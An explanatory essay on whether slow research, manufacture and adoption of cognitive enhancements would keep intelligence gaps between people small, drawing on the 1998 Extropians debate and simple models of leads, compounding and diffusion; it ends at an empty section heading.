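# Whether slow research, manufacturing and distribution would prevent a sudden gap in intelligence between people

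## What the argument claims and what it depends on

Cognitive enhancement means using a drug, nutrient, genetic choice, implant or tool to improve a person's ability to learn, remember, reason or solve problems. Coffee and pocket calculators are mild examples. More ambitious proposals include embryo selection, in which parents use genetic predictions of a trait to choose among embryos from in vitro fertilisation, and brain-computer interfaces, which link the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or sending signals to it.

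Writers on these technologies disagree about whether one of them could make a small group of people suddenly far more intelligent than everyone else. Some think it could not. An enhancement is a product, and somebody has to research it, test it, manufacture it and sell it. All of that takes time, and by the time a better version comes along most people can have the earlier one. Step by step, the argument runs:

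1. An enhancement has to go through research, manufacture and distribution before most people can use it.
2. Each of those stages takes years.
3. Each new version adds a modest amount to its users' ability.
4. Therefore most people can acquire one version before the next puts its first users far ahead.

Step 4 does not quite follow from steps 1 to 3. Those steps give the length of each stage only as "years", but step 4 also requires that a version not take many times longer to reach most people than the next version takes to develop. If research took two years and distribution took thirty, all three premises would hold, but the first users would be fifteen versions ahead of everyone else.

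The research cycle is the time from the start of work on an enhancement to a version that works and that people are allowed to use, or, for later versions, the time from one version to the next. Manufacturing ramp-up is the further time until factories can supply most people who want the product. The adoption lag is the time between when the first users get a technology and when some later group does. It includes most of the ramp-up, as well as delays from other causes such as price, regulation, a shortage of clinics or reluctance. Technology diffusion is the spread of a technology through a population, which usually starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. A lead is how far first users are ahead of everyone else, measured in years, versions or ability. The choice of measure matters because a five-year lead is only half a version if the technology changes once a decade.

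### Origin of the debate

The argument is largely a reply to predictions of very fast change. The best known came from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and he listed four routes to it. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, or large computer networks might do so together with their users. Interfaces between people and computers might become so close that the users would count as superhuman. Biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect. The last two routes are forms of cognitive enhancement. Vinge called the work on networks and interfaces intelligence amplification, and he thought it would be much easier than pure AI because developers could build on a human mind that already works.

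Vinge expected the change to be fast whichever route came first. He reasoned that once greater-than-human minds drive progress, it will speed up and produce still more intelligent minds in even less time. He compared this with the way people can test plans in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection, which often limits how quickly animals adapt. The mathematician I. J. Good had described the same loop in 1965, in which more intelligent agents design still more intelligent ones at a rising pace, and called it an intelligence explosion. Vinge thought this runaway progress would probably outpace every earlier technical revolution, and he wondered what the world would look like "a month or two (or a day or two)" after it began. He wrote much less about who would have the new abilities, though he passed on an informal reviewer's remark that intelligence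 amplification for individuals "creates a rather sinister elite".

Five years later, the economist Robin Hanson sought closer scrutiny of the idea. He invited 34 people to comment, and 13 did, as he recounts in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. They included the philosopher Max More, who doubted that everything would change so fast, and Anders Sandberg, who asked how quickly technology spreads. Vinge answered the commentators, and a two-week debate followed on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technological change. In his answer to More, Vinge maintained that the transition would be "superfast", but he added that a slow one would be much safer and that he hoped for it.

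In the email list exchange among Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), he conceded a little more, writing that intelligence amplification "might be slow in developing" and might then become explosive once it happened. Both can be true, because a first version can take decades and its successors months. He also ranked the outcomes by likelihood, in what he called a foolish bet. Intelligence amplification came joint third, behind a very hard takeoff from finely distributed computer systems and behind the possibility that nothing of the kind happens because software becomes too complex to manage.

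"Takeoff" means the transition to greater-than-human intelligence. In a talk, Vinge (2005) called a takeoff soft if it takes years, perhaps with a debatable start and end. He called it hard if it takes a very short time, perhaps less than 100 hours, and has no obvious precursors. Other writers use looser definitions, allowing decades for a soft takeoff and up to some months for a hard one.

### Three separate claims

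Someone who says that slow research and manufacture rule out a sudden gap may be making any of these claims:

- No sudden jump occurs. The ability of the best-equipped people never rises steeply within a short time.
- No group stays far ahead. Whatever lead the first users gain, the others soon close it or at least keep it small.
- Most people actually get the enhancement.

The three claims are easy to confuse because all of them are true in the comfortable case, but one can be true while another is false. Vinge mentioned the idea of an Internet that wakes up along with all mankind, which would be an enormous jump with no gap between people. If an enhancement added 5% per decade and only wealthy families ever bought it, nobody would notice a jump in any given year, yet after a century the buyers would be about 63% above everyone else. A one-off product that added 5% and appealed to a tenth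 of the population would put no group far ahead, although most people would never have it.

"Far ahead" also needs a definition. The most demanding standard is a lead large enough for its holder to prevail over all rivals combined, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. A much smaller lead can still determine who gets the best jobs, so evidence against a decisive strategic advantage is weak evidence against a large lead.

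The claim that most people get the enhancement is the easiest to take for granted, since step 4 covers only whether they can acquire it. Price, law or biology may stop them. Vinge suggested that one way to build a high-bandwidth link to the brain was to have the electronics in place while the brain forms in the embryo, because he thought inserting a grid of receivers into a finished brain would not work. He proposed animal experiments and expected no success in the first years. If this were the only method, no adult could get the enhancement at any price, and most of the population would lack it until a generation of enhanced children had grown up.

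### A simple model of the lead

A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates how the quantities are related. Suppose each version multiplies its users' ability by g, a new version comes out every T years (the research cycle), and everyone else gets each version L years after the first users (the adoption lag).

After t years the first users have had about t/T versions, so their ability stands at g^(t/T) times its starting level. Everyone else stands where the first users stood L years earlier, at g^((t − L)/T). Dividing the first expression by the second removes t:

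average lead ≈ g^(L/T)

The exponent L/T is the number of versions that come out while everyone else waits for one. The formula gives an average because versions arrive in steps. With T = 10 and L = 5, for example, the first users are 5% ahead for five years and then level with everyone else for five years, so their average lead is about 2.5%. The table uses g = 1.05, a gain of 5% per version, and varies the other values. Its last column gives the time the first users need to double their own starting ability, which takes about 14 versions.

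| Research cycle T | Adoption lag L | Versions during the lag (L/T) | Average lead | Time for first users to double their ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5 years | 0.5 | 2.5% | 142 years |
| 1 year | 5 years | 5 | 28% | 14 years |
| 3 months | 5 years | 20 | 165% | 3.6 years |
| 10 years | 50 years | 5 | 28% | 142 years |
| 1 year | 6 months | 0.5 | 2.5% | 14 years |

The first three rows have the same adoption lag and gain per version, but the lead ranges from negligible to more than two and a half times everyone else's ability. A three-month cycle is hard to imagine for a drug or an implant, but easier to imagine for software. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* treats the time needed to train each new generation of AI systems as something that slows progress, and supposes that this time could be a matter of months.

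The first users' lead depends on how long adoption takes relative to the research cycle. Slow research narrows the lead, but slow manufacturing and distribution mostly widen it, because everyone else has to wait while the first users move on to the next version. This is a problem for the usual form of the argument, which counts all three as obstacles to a gap.

There are two exceptions on the manufacturing side. If a plant needs two years before it can supply its first customer, every group waits two years longer and the lead stays the same. If a company cannot start on the next version until sales of the last one have paid for it, a slow ramp-up lengthens both the research cycle and the lag, and the two effects partly cancel.

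Slow research also protects less when projects overlap. The T in the formula is the interval between versions, which can be far shorter than the time needed to develop one. A laboratory that starts a ten-year project every year will finish one a year from the tenth year on. If the gains add up, its customers are in the second row of the table rather than the first. So a ten-year development time for an enhancement is not evidence of a small lead unless one also knows how many projects are under way and whether a person can combine their results.

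The lead is 28% whether research and distribution are both fast (second row) or both slow (fourth row). However, a lead takes about L years to open fully, which is five years in the second row and fifty in the fourth. Over fifty years a legislature can subsidise the product, regulators can act on side effects, and rivals can copy the design. Vinge made a similar point about hard takeoffs in his 2005 talk. He compared their warning signs to those of an avalanche or an earthquake, and thought such an event quite possibly beyond rational planning. As part of his remedy, he said that the more people who can benefit from research on intelligence amplification, the better. In the model, widening access in this way means reducing L.

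The 1998 debate briefly covered this ratio, without the algebra. Hal Finney suggested that new ideas might leave the laboratories far faster than society could absorb them, and he foresaw a "social shear" in which some people push forward while others hang back. In that case, T falls while L stays the same. Hanson replied that growth had long worked this way, since there had always been more ideas than people could implement. But his reply concerns the economy as a whole, which can grow steadily while the people furthest ahead increase their lead. L may also fall along with T. In 1993, Vinge noted that ideas that once took decades to enter the general culture now seemed to take about eighteen months, although he allowed that he might be losing his imagination with age.

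The model simplifies the population into two groups, so the answer depends on which people L describes. The lag for the median person in a rich country will be shorter than for the poorest tenth of the world. The model also treats ability as a quantity that can be multiplied, which IQ is not. IQ scores place people relative to one another and have no true zero, so an IQ of 105 is not 5% more intelligence than an IQ of 100. It is safer to read g as a gain in something countable, such as how many problems of a given kind a person solves in a day.

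The argument also depends more on step 3, the modest gain per version, than that step's brief wording suggests. If research is as slow as in the first row but a version doubles its users' ability, the first users are twice as able as everyone else for five years out of every ten, and they gain that advantage all at once on the day they get the version. Slow cycles limit how often such a jump can happen but don't reduce its size.

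Finally, the formula holds T constant. If a lead in ability lets its holders do research faster, each cycle is shorter than the last and the lead grows instead of settling at a fixed level. Sandberg (2009) found in *An overview of models of technological singularity* that even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth in models of the time.

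## The case that slow cycles keep leads small

Three contributors to Hanson's 1998 discussion gave reasons to expect small leads. Max More described obstacles that even a very fast mind would meet, Hanson explained why gains in intelligence might not compound, and Anders Sandberg discussed how new technology spreads. All three were responding to Vinge's prediction of runaway progress in the world as a whole. Only Sandberg dealt directly with gaps between people, so the other two arguments need some adapting to apply to leads.

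### What a faster mind still has to wait for

More had no doubt that people would one day build AI with human-level intelligence and could then speed it up. But he doubted that vastly better minds would follow at once, or that they would change the world within days or weeks if they did. He argued that even a superfast mind would have to run experiments and wait for the results, and would keep some human limits, such as a restricted ability to handle long chains of reasoning. Cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and can divide a problem among themselves, yet they have not produced anything smarter. More concluded that speed would make little difference without fundamentally better ideas about intelligence, and that enormous improvements might take years, decades or even centuries.

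Suppose an enhancement takes ten years to develop, with six years of thinking and design and four of trials. Researchers who think ten times faster would finish the first part in about seven months, but the whole project would still take 4.6 years. Even infinitely fast thinkers would need four years for the trials, so faster thinking could shorten the research cycle by a factor of 2.5 at most.

This floor applies only to experiments that nobody can shorten or replace. Vinge's case for speed rested largely on simulation, and a better thinker might also need fewer trials or run more of them at once. But simulation is least convincing where mistakes are dangerous. Alexander Chislenko, another contributor to the 1998 discussion, made this point about software that evolves by trial and error. He expected high safety requirements to limit its use in areas such as nuclear power plants and heart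 transplants. An implant or drug that alters a healthy person's brain seems likely to face similar requirements, and some side effects may take years to appear even in a well-designed trial.

More also argued that a superintelligence that wanted to change the world would need plenty of money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, and would mostly have to work at their pace. Physical changes would take time unless advanced nanotechnology and robotics already existed. He pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades before productivity gains became apparent, because companies first had to reorganise their work. He therefore expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", with the pace of change depending on how many superintelligences there were and how far they outperformed everyone else. He thought a few superfast minds would make little difference, but millions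 working together would bring rapid improvements.

In their 2002 dialogue, *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, More and Kurzweil treated the surge as a distinct version of the Singularity idea. More's newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*, carried two essays on the Singularity in 2025, including *Putting Brakes on the Singularity*.

Most of these obstacles make a lead less useful without making it smaller. A person who is twice as able as everyone else is still twice as able while waiting for a committee. Another of the 1998 commentators accepted a large gap. He expected most of humanity to take no part in the Singularity, but thought any group that pulled ahead would still depend on the rest for physical power.

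More's argument against a large gap is separate and much shorter. He thought superintelligence would most likely come from closer integration of people and machines, and that in that case it could quickly become widespread. This assumes people would adopt it quickly, which fits poorly with his example of office computers. Perhaps people buy a technology quickly and are slow only in learning to use it. If so, the first people to learn have a lead even after everyone owns the product.

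Eliezer Yudkowsky expected a very rapid transition, but he thought More had raised the best objection in the discussion. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) conceded that people all operate at roughly the same level of intelligence, which might indicate a bottleneck that AI would also hit. He still expected a program that understood its own design to get past it. That argument applies to software and does not carry over to drugs or implants.

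### Why gains might not compound

Hanson questioned the idea of an intelligence explosion. He thought some people had in mind a single engineer whose task is to make itself 1% smarter, and who finds the task equally hard every time. Suppose the first round takes a year. The next takes 1/1.01 years because the engineer now works 1% faster, and so on. The total time for an endless series of rounds is

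1 + 1/1.01 + 1/1.01² + … = 101 years

so the engineer's intelligence would reach infinity within about a century.

The result holds only if the task stays equally hard. If each round is 1% harder than the last, the extra difficulty cancels the extra speed, so every round takes a year and intelligence grows at a steady 1% a year. If each round is 2% harder, progress slows, and a round takes almost two years by the time the engineer's intelligence has doubled.

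Hanson thought the task would get harder because people make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable concepts early, and the benefit of further schooling eventually falls. Factory workers get more productive with practice, but typically by less and less. Average IQ scores rose dramatically over the twentieth century, but the rise did not speed up. Computers made chip engineers more capable for decades without accelerating Moore's law, the regular doubling of chip density.

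The IQ example is weak evidence about a feedback loop, since few of the people whose scores rose were working on ways to raise scores. The chip example is better because each generation of computers helped engineers design the next. The steady pace of improvement in chips suggests that the work got harder about as fast as the engineers got more capable, which is the middle case above. The difference between Hanson's argument and the models with increasing returns that Sandberg later reviewed is also whether difficulty or ability grows faster.

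Hanson also argued that if people could suddenly do certain calculations faster, some kinds of production would get cheaper and world output would jump once. Afterwards, the economy would have no particular reason to grow faster than before. By the same reasoning, a one-time gain for a group of enhanced people would neither widen nor fade by itself. If the group jumps 20% ahead and both sides then grow at the same rate, it stays 20% ahead until the others get the enhancement too. So Hanson's argument supports small leads only if combined with an account of how the others catch up.

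Hanson argued in *Economics Of The Singularity*, a later essay in IEEE Spectrum, that a complex product has thousands of parts, so even a spectacular improvement to one of them usually improves the whole only slightly. Personal computers, for example, doubled in power for a given price every couple of years, while people using word processors noticed little change. He added that most small improvements come from people who build and use a product, not from research laboratories, so a product tends to improve faster the more people use it.

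This is a good economic reason to doubt that a small elite could keep an enhancement to itself and get far ahead, because an enhancement with few users would improve slowly. Sandberg had argued in 1998 that a technology very few people can afford will be very expensive and less profitable than one with a mass market. But a developer could sell last year's version to millions of people, learn from their experience, and offer the newest version to a few.

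The essay also argues that the world economy should grow most smoothly of all, because it has more interacting parts than anything else people have made. Growth was fairly steady between 1950 and 2003, and Hanson found no acceleration that he could attribute to a particular technology.

But he made one large exception. Human time and attention are the scarcest resource in the economy, and about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages. Machines that could replace people in most mental work would therefore affect nearly everything at once. Hanson noted that growth had accelerated 60- to 250-fold when farming replaced hunting and again when industry replaced farming. Another such change would cut the time in which the world economy doubles from about fifteen years to somewhere between three weeks and three months. (The essay gives a week to a month.)

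Hanson (1998) held similar views. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, he read historical trends as suggesting a switch to a fast mode of growth in roughly a century and a half, though he allowed that a new technology might bring it sooner if it greatly raised the rate of return. By October he had a model in which machines that substitute for human labour could easily raise growth rates tenfold or more, according to a summary Yudkowsky quoted in *Re: Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*. He was sceptical of minds that improve themselves without limit, but had no objection in principle to very fast change.

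The faster economies grow, the larger the gap in wealth that a given delay creates. If one group's economy runs a year behind the leaders' and output doubles every fifteen years, the leaders are about 5% richer. If output doubles every month, the same delay makes them about 4,000 times richer. The second case is extreme and assumes that none of the leaders' growth reaches the others in the meantime.

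### How the technology reaches everyone else

Sandberg began his 1998 essay with the case for worry, which is that differences between groups will grow if technological change builds on itself and outpaces the spread of knowledge. Rich countries can pay for more scientists and engineers, who speed up growth further. Many researchers in developing countries could not afford the journals in their fields. He also accepted that a useful technology gives its first users an advantage that makes them more likely to get the next one early.

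He contrasted this with the way new products usually spread. Adoption follows an S-shaped curve, starting with enthusiasts, rich novelty seekers and a few specialists, followed by a large share of other people. He cited a graph from *Forbes* magazine in which the technologies shown spread faster and faster over time. Whether measured adoption rates support this is a separate question. His own example was the mobile phone. In the 1980s Swedes nicknamed it the yuppie's teddy bear because almost nobody else had one, but by 1998 a sizeable share of Swedes owned one and it no longer signified wealth.

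The phone is a rather favourable example because a phone becomes more useful when other people have phones, so early buyers gain from its spread. But some benefits of a cognitive enhancement, such as help in winning a university place or a promotion, are greatest while the other candidates lack it. Its users would then have less reason to want it to spread, although the seller would still want more customers.

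Sandberg applied the same reasoning to genetic enhancement. Critics feared that heritable genetic changes would turn the rich into a genetic upper class. He replied that differences would become noticeable only if the technology took much longer than a human generation to spread, which he thought highly unlikely. In terms of the model of the lead, a family can add a round of genetic improvements about once every thirty years. If the technology reaches everyone else in ten years, the early families gain only a third of a round in that time.

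Slow cycles are a good reason to doubt that a hereditary class would move further ahead with each generation. They are a weaker reason to doubt that there would be noticeable differences, because people keep their genes for life. A ten-year adoption lag would still produce ten year groups of schoolchildren in which some had the enhancement and others did not, and they would compete with one another until they retired. Early families would not always come out ahead, though, because a child born later could have a newer version and the early families' children could not upgrade.

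Sandberg also discussed how technology spreads through trade in knowledge, which, unlike goods, the seller still has after selling it. Even a very advanced group might do better by specialising and trading with others, and teaching them would then make them better customers and partners. Open publication spreads knowledge further, since anyone who can get a scientific paper can use it without having contributed anything. But he noted that people with advanced knowledge may trade it mainly with one another, which would speed its spread among those already ahead without helping anyone else.

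Sandberg's last argument was about the size of the leading group. As knowledge grows, people have to specialise, and a development project may need experts in many fields. A small group will lack some of them, and if it hires them it will no longer be small. He guessed that the smallest group able to keep developing technology indefinitely was somewhere between the population of a small nation and the entire world economy.

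That makes it hard for a few hundred people to get ahead in every field, which is what he claimed. But a group could be far ahead in intelligence with a lead in a single field if it could buy everything else, as a drug company can buy its microscopes. The group's suppliers and staff would not automatically share in the lead, since someone can work on a component of an implant without receiving one.

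### Enhancing everyone slowly

The forum post *Singularity the hard way* recommends slowness as a strategy, whereas the arguments so far treat it as an obstacle that happens to protect people. The post proposes that humanity as a whole become superintelligent, starting with universal literacy, perhaps by giving every child a cheap tablet computer, and possibly continuing with brain-computer interfaces. This would take centuries at the least, which its author thought was slow enough for a significant fraction of people to receive enhancements at about the same time, so that nobody could get far enough ahead to stop the others. People with bad intentions would be outnumbered by equally intelligent people with good ones.

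In the comments, the author agreed that each doubling of IQ might take a decade or longer, so that everyone had time to keep up. IQ cannot meaningfully be doubled, but the proposal can be read as doubling some measurable ability. Even then, a decade per doubling does not guarantee that leads stay small. People who get each improvement first would stay 41% more able than someone who gets it five years late, and eight times as able as someone who gets it thirty years late. To keep the lead below 10%, improvements would have to reach everyone in under seventeen months.

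Other commenters disputed different assumptions. One asked what slaveholders would have done with two or three times their intelligence, and called it far-fetched to assume that everyone would improve at the same time and rate and remain well disposed to others. Another pointed out that about 84% of people could already read, so universal literacy would increase the number of readers by only about a fifth. A third expected machines to outpace people. The post concedes that someone will probably build a more traditional AI before the slow process is complete.

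Still, the proposal states what the other arguments leave implicit, that a slow pace keeps differences in intelligence small only if the enhancement is generally available at each step. The author also relied on general availability, but admitted to being unsure how it would come about.

### What would survive much faster research

Each of these arguments relies on a premise about research, manufacturing or distribution. The table covers how well each premise would hold up if the research cycle shrank from, say, ten years to one.

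| Premise | Stage | If research became much faster |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments take time that faster thinking cannot save | Research | No longer true of the experiments that matter |
| Each improvement is harder than the last | Research | May still be true, but something has outweighed it |
| A small group lacks the specialists it needs | Research | Weaker if the new methods let people do without specialists |
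| Products improve mainly through use | Research and distribution | Still true, and favours enhancements with many users |
| Inventors need money and the help of slower organisations | All three | Still true, but may delay other people's access as well |
| Factories need time for retooling and testing | Manufacture | Still true, and usually widens the lead |
| New technologies spread faster and faster | Distribution | Protects only if adoption speeds up as much as research |

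The premises that limit how fast leaders can improve mostly concern research, so faster research would remove or weaken them. Manufacturing would still be slow, but that does not keep leads small. Wide use would still help developers improve a product, but it does not ensure that everyone has the latest version.

The usual argument treats adoption, the remaining stage, as slow too. Sandberg instead thought differences would stay limited because distribution is fast and getting faster, and he warned that one has to compare its speed with the speed at which new technologies emerge. His version fits the formula for the lead better.

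Earlier in 1998, Sandberg had asked on the Extropians list whether equalising forces such as open publication were enough to keep differences finite, and had answered, "I doubt it". His post, *Re: Singularity or Holocaust?* (Sandberg, 1998), sketched equations in which each group grows exponentially at the same rate k, while diffusion links it to the others. In the simplest version, diffusion pulls every group towards the average at a rate d, so the gap between any two groups changes at the rate k − d. If k is 5% a year and d is 2%, the gap grows by 3% a year for ever. But the average grows by 5% a year, so the gap shrinks relative to the average. Differences can therefore grow without limit while people become more equal in proportion.

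Those equations give every group the same underlying growth rate, which assumes away the possibility that a lead helps its holders grow faster. A small change allows for it. Let the leaders grow at rate a and everyone else at a slower rate b, and let the others also close a fraction c of the remaining gap each year by learning from the leaders, who lose nothing by it. The ratio of the leaders' ability to everyone else's then settles at

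1 + (a − b)/c

If a is 10%, b is 4% and c is 12%, the leaders end up 50% ahead. Doubling only the growth rates, a and b, would put them 100% ahead. Doubling all three would keep the lead at 50%, although everyone would advance much faster.

Sandberg's 1998 essay ends with the same uncertainty. He wrote that he had assumed little about methods of amplifying intelligence, which would greatly speed up growth but could also greatly speed up diffusion. It was not obvious to him whether they would drive people apart or bring them closer together. He named better trade, communication and education as factors that might tip the balance, and all three could raise c in the formula. In *Re: Incomplete Singularity*, Sandberg (2000) still counted the prospect of most people being left behind among the main frightening arguments against the Singularity, and considered it a problem for any knowledge economy.

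## The case that early users pull away while others wait

Some writers accept that enhancements take years to reach most people, but argue that this delay gives the first users time to pull away. In their view, a person who gets an enhancement ten years early has ten years of better work and higher earnings, and can spend the extra income on the next version.

### How a lead could feed itself

Sandberg described this process in *Re: Singularity or Holocaust?*, the February 1998 post in which he doubted that equalising forces would keep differences finite. He was answering a fear that only some of the rich and powerful would come through the Singularity. He imagined owning good equipment for intelligence amplification, using it to earn enough to buy or develop better equipment, and then doing the same again. A slightly less bright neighbour would improve too, but would fall further and further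 behind.

His essay later that year relied on the weaker claim that people with an advantage now are more likely to get the next useful technology early. That would keep the same people ahead, but their lead would grow only if being ahead also sped up research or let them buy more.

In *The End of Rough Equality of Intelligence* (2011), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard observed that people today all have roughly the same intelligence, since they can learn each other's languages and share the same daily skills. He expected people to grow further apart if their intelligence came to depend on how large a brain they could afford, and their wealth on their intelligence, because wealth and intelligence would each increase the other. The most intelligent would speak languages that others could never learn, which would shut most people out of social decisions. He applied the same argument to machines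 that serve different people, and thought politics would probably favour teaming AI with the wealthy and powerful.

Three years earlier, in *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract*, Hibbard (2008) pointed out that some people amass nearly a million times the wealth of an average person even in democracies where intelligence is roughly uniform. He thought that if they could buy "commensurately more intelligent brains" and live indefinitely, they would eventually own and rule the world. He also expected the law to give people of different intelligence different rights, because it already treats children and people with intellectual disabilities differently.

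Feedback does not always lead to runaway divergence, however. Suppose that someone who is 10% richer can buy 5% more intelligence, and that this raises their wealth by a further 2.5%. The extra wealth buys a little more intelligence, which earns a little more, and so on. The total advantage in wealth is

10% + 2.5% + 0.625% + … ≈ 13.3%

because each round returns only a quarter of what went into it. The gap would grow without limit if each round returned more than went in, for instance if 10% more wealth bought enough intelligence to raise wealth by another 12%.

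Savings can widen the gap even when this feedback is weak. If enhanced investors earned 6% a year and everyone else earned 4%, the ratio between the two groups' wealth would double about every 36 years, even if no one bought another enhancement.

Hibbard's million-fold comparison also assumes that more money keeps buying more intelligence. A thousand doses of a drug are not a thousand times as effective as one, and parents can choose only among the embryos they have. The assumption is more plausible for the case Hibbard had in mind, an artificial brain that its owner can enlarge by adding hardware. For most drugs and genetic choices, a billionaire could get the product earlier than other people but could not get much more benefit from it.

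Hibbard proposed a new social contract as a remedy. Anyone who wanted much more than normal human intelligence would have to value the long-term life satisfaction of all other intelligent minds. A highly intelligent mind would also add computing resources only if it expected doing so to bring a net increase in other people's happiness. The second condition would interrupt the loop at the point where wealth buys more intelligence. But the mind that wanted the resources would also judge whether others would benefit, so the rule would work only if designers had already given it the right motives.

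### A worked example of compounding

In this illustration, which uses invented numbers, each version adds 10% to its users' ability and makes them 10% faster at research. The first version takes five years to develop, and everyone else gets each version ten years after the first users.

The second version takes 5/1.1 years, or about four and a half, and the third takes 5/1.1² years. The time needed for n versions is

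t = 5 + 5/1.1 + … + 5/1.1^(n − 1) = 55 × (1 − 1/1.1^n)

Since ability after n versions is 1.1^n times its starting level, rearranging gives

ability of first users = 55/(55 − t)

From year 10, everyone else has the ability the first users had ten years earlier, which is 55/(65 − t). The lead is therefore (65 − t)/(55 − t). These formulas treat improvement as continuous, although new versions arrive in steps.

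Hanson expected research to get harder, which would change the result greatly. If each version is 10% harder to develop than the last, versions keep arriving every five years and everyone else stays two versions behind the early users, who lead by a factor of 1.1² = 1.21.

| Year | Lead if research stays equally hard | Lead if each version is 5% harder | Lead if each version is 10% harder |
|---|---|---|---|
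| 10 | 1.22-fold | 1.22-fold | 1.21-fold |
| 20 | 1.29-fold | 1.24-fold | 1.21-fold |
| 30 | 1.40-fold | 1.27-fold | 1.21-fold |
| 45 | 2.00-fold | 1.34-fold | 1.21-fold |

For the first ten or twenty years, the three cases look similar. An observer at year 20 who measured leads of 1.21 and 1.29 in two surveys would probably attribute the difference to measurement error. So a small, apparently stable early lead is poor evidence that compounding will not happen later.

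If research stays equally hard, ability in the model becomes infinite at year 55, so something outside the model must prevent this. In the intermediate case, ability becomes infinite at year 110, which fits Sandberg's finding about small increasing returns.

The fixed ten-year lag matters as much as the difficulty of research. By year 45 in the first case, a new version arrives about every eleven months, so ten years is a long wait. If the lag shrank in step with the research cycle, everyone else would stay two versions behind and the lead would stay at 1.21-fold. The lag at year 45 would then have to be about two years.

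The example also assumes that the first users do the research, or at least that their extra ability speeds it up. If the first users were bankers and the researchers were not enhanced, the bankers would have a lead but would not shorten the cycle, except perhaps indirectly by paying for more research.

Replying to Sandberg's post, Hanson objected to models of this kind in general. He wrote that economists had already done a great deal of work on growth, and he urged people to start from standard growth models "rather than just making up functional forms". His criticism also applies to the example above, because its outcome depends mostly on how quickly research gets harder. A convincing forecast would have to estimate that rate from evidence.

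### Cheaper versions and mass markets

Most replies to the case for compounding concern the market. Prices usually fall after a product's launch, as manufacturers gain experience and competitors appear, but how long people wait depends on how fast prices fall. Suppose an enhancement costs $100,000 at first and most people can pay $1,000. They must wait about 21 years if the price falls by 20% a year, but less than seven if it halves every year.

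Falling prices therefore keep the lead small only if they drop quickly relative to the research cycle. A quick drop is easier for a pill with cheap ingredients than for an implant that needs several hours of a surgeon's time. It is also easier when competitors may copy the product, since a patent holder can keep the price high until the patent expires, even for a pill that is cheap to make.

Philip Witham, another member of the Extropians list, thought sellers would spread enhancements out of self-interest. Replying to Sandberg the same day, he compared the compounding argument to predicting that whoever owned the most computing power would earn the most from it, buy still more, and soon own most of the world's supply. Instead, Witham observed, most computing power was in cheap computers. He expected the same of improvements to the mind, because sales pay for design work and billions of people,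 who together would remain richer than any individual, would want a cheap improvement.

The comparison is helpful, but it concerns total computing power. Even if most of that power were in cheap machines, the best-equipped person could have thousands of times as much as anyone else. Likewise, an enhanced person who is poorer than billions of other people combined lacks the decisive advantage that Bostrom defined, but may still be far ahead of each of them.

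The seller must also earn more from a large market than from a small one. A company that sells to 100 million people at a profit of $100 each makes $10 billion. It could make the same by selling to 1,000 people at a profit of $10 million each, and those buyers might pay that much because nobody else had the product. Some enhancements might be worth more to use than to sell. If one made investors much better at predicting markets, its inventor might keep it and trade.

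Witham also expected trade to narrow the gap between people. Someone far ahead would find other people's goods and services very cheap, while they could rarely afford hers. Over time the imbalance would raise the value of what they sold, and they would partly catch up. This mechanism can balance trade between two unequal groups, but it does not make their incomes equal, and rich and poor countries can trade for decades while the poor ones stay poor.

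Late adopters may also get a better product than the first users got, for less money. Suppose again that a new version arrives every five years and adds 10%. If everyone else buys the newest version every ten years, they catch up with the first users at each purchase, then fall 10% behind five years later. Their average disadvantage is about 5%, compared with 21% if they always get each version ten years late.

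Late adopters can catch up only if they can skip to the newest version and use it without years of practice on the earlier ones. If the first users cannot upgrade, because the enhancement is in their genes or an implant is dangerous to replace, late adopters may even overtake them. However, the first users keep whatever wealth they gained in the meantime, such as houses and company shares that earlier versions helped them buy, even if everyone later has equal access to the newest one.

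### Advantages of rank and shared benefits

How much an early lead harms the people behind depends on what they would use the enhancement for. When the benefit comes from ranking above others, one person's gain is another's loss. For example, if 1,000 people apply for 100 university places and 100 of them have an enhancement that improves exam results, those 100 may take every place. If all 1,000 have it, their chances are the same as before, but they have all paid for it.

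Some benefits of enhancement reach people who never use it. If enhanced researchers develop a better malaria vaccine, a child who receives it benefits as much as a researcher's child does. The same enhancement can both disadvantage and benefit other people, as when an enhanced chemist wins a job from an unenhanced rival and then discovers a useful drug.

In the compounding example, if research stays equally hard, the first users have 5.5 times their starting ability at year 45, and everyone else has 2.75 times theirs. Everyone else can do far more than before and also benefits from the first users' discoveries. But they are at a disadvantage in any contest with the first users, who were their equals at the start and are now twice as able.

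Spillovers from users to non-users also weaken Hibbard's loop. If customers get most of the value of an enhanced engineer's inventions, the engineer has less to spend on the next enhancement. The loop is strongest when users keep the gains, as they do when they win a larger share of something in fixed supply, such as land or high office. Rank also tends to outlast the difference in ability; for example, a person who became a judge thanks to an early enhancement remains a judge after everyone else has caught up.

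In Sandberg's 1998 equations, absolute gaps between groups can grow while proportional ones shrink. The equations also include a term for the resources a group uses to share its knowledge. If sharing takes no resources, as when a group publishes its results online, the absolute gap grows at the full rate of growth. Sandberg concluded that the leaders could not close the gap merely by helping others, and would have to slow their own growth.

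People who fall behind may still do very well. For example, suppose two groups start with abilities of 200 and 100. Each grows continuously at 5% a year and also gains 1% of their combined ability every year through free sharing. After fifty years, their abilities are about 5,576 and 4,358. The absolute gap has grown from 100 to about 1,218, while the ratio has fallen from 2 to 1.28. The weaker group has about 44 times its original ability, but it still comes second in every contest.

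This assumes that both groups can use whatever the other discovers. Hibbard's point about languages suggests that this is only partly true. People can take a medicine without understanding its chemistry, so a wide gap in intelligence would not stop useful products from spreading. The gap would matter more in politics, where people have to follow an argument before they can object to it. Hibbard compared the likely result to the way adults exclude children from important decisions.

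Shared benefits may not prevent conflict either. Sandberg expected some people to resent those ahead even if most of those behind benefited from them. He also thought differences would grow fastest within the leading group, because its members would be advancing fastest. The first users might then divide into rival groups.

### Slow diffusion as an injustice

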